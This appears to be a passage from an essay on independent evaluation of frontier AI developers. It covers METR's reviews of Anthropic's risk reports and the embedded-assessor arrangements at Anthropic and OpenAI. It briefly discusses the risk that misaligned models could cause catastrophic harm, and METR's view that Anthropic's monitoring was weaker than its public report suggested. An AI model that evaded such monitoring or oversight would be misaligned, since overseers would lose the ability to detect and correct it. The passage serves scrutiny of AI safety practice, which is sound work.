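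In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic then sent a revised version, which METR also reviewed. Another METR review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These reviews seem to have improved Anthropic's reports, but better-argued reports do not make its models safer.

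METR gave its most detailed verdict on misalignment on 20 October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

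METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic had announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

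OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. A short delay may be justified while the company fixes a weakness, but a delay past a model's launch would deprive customers of the warning when they most need it.

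Redactions are less of a problem if the assessor can tell readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Giving critics access and letting them publish is substantial evidence that a company's compliance is not just cosmetic, since a company that wanted only a favourable assessment would be unwise to do so. METR has published unfavourable conclusions, and OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after outside testers found gaps in it.

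The answer is incomplete because the companies still choose their assessors and can decline to renew the arrangement. An assessor that depends on continued access may hesitate to criticise as freely as it is allowed to. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is also generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government will act on them.

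The arrangements also cover only a small part of responsible AI. METR's reviews of Anthropic concern catastrophic risks from a few of the most advanced models. In New York, auditors of hiring software usually cannot examine the supplier's system or training data, and the employer that hires the auditors decides whether the law applies to it.
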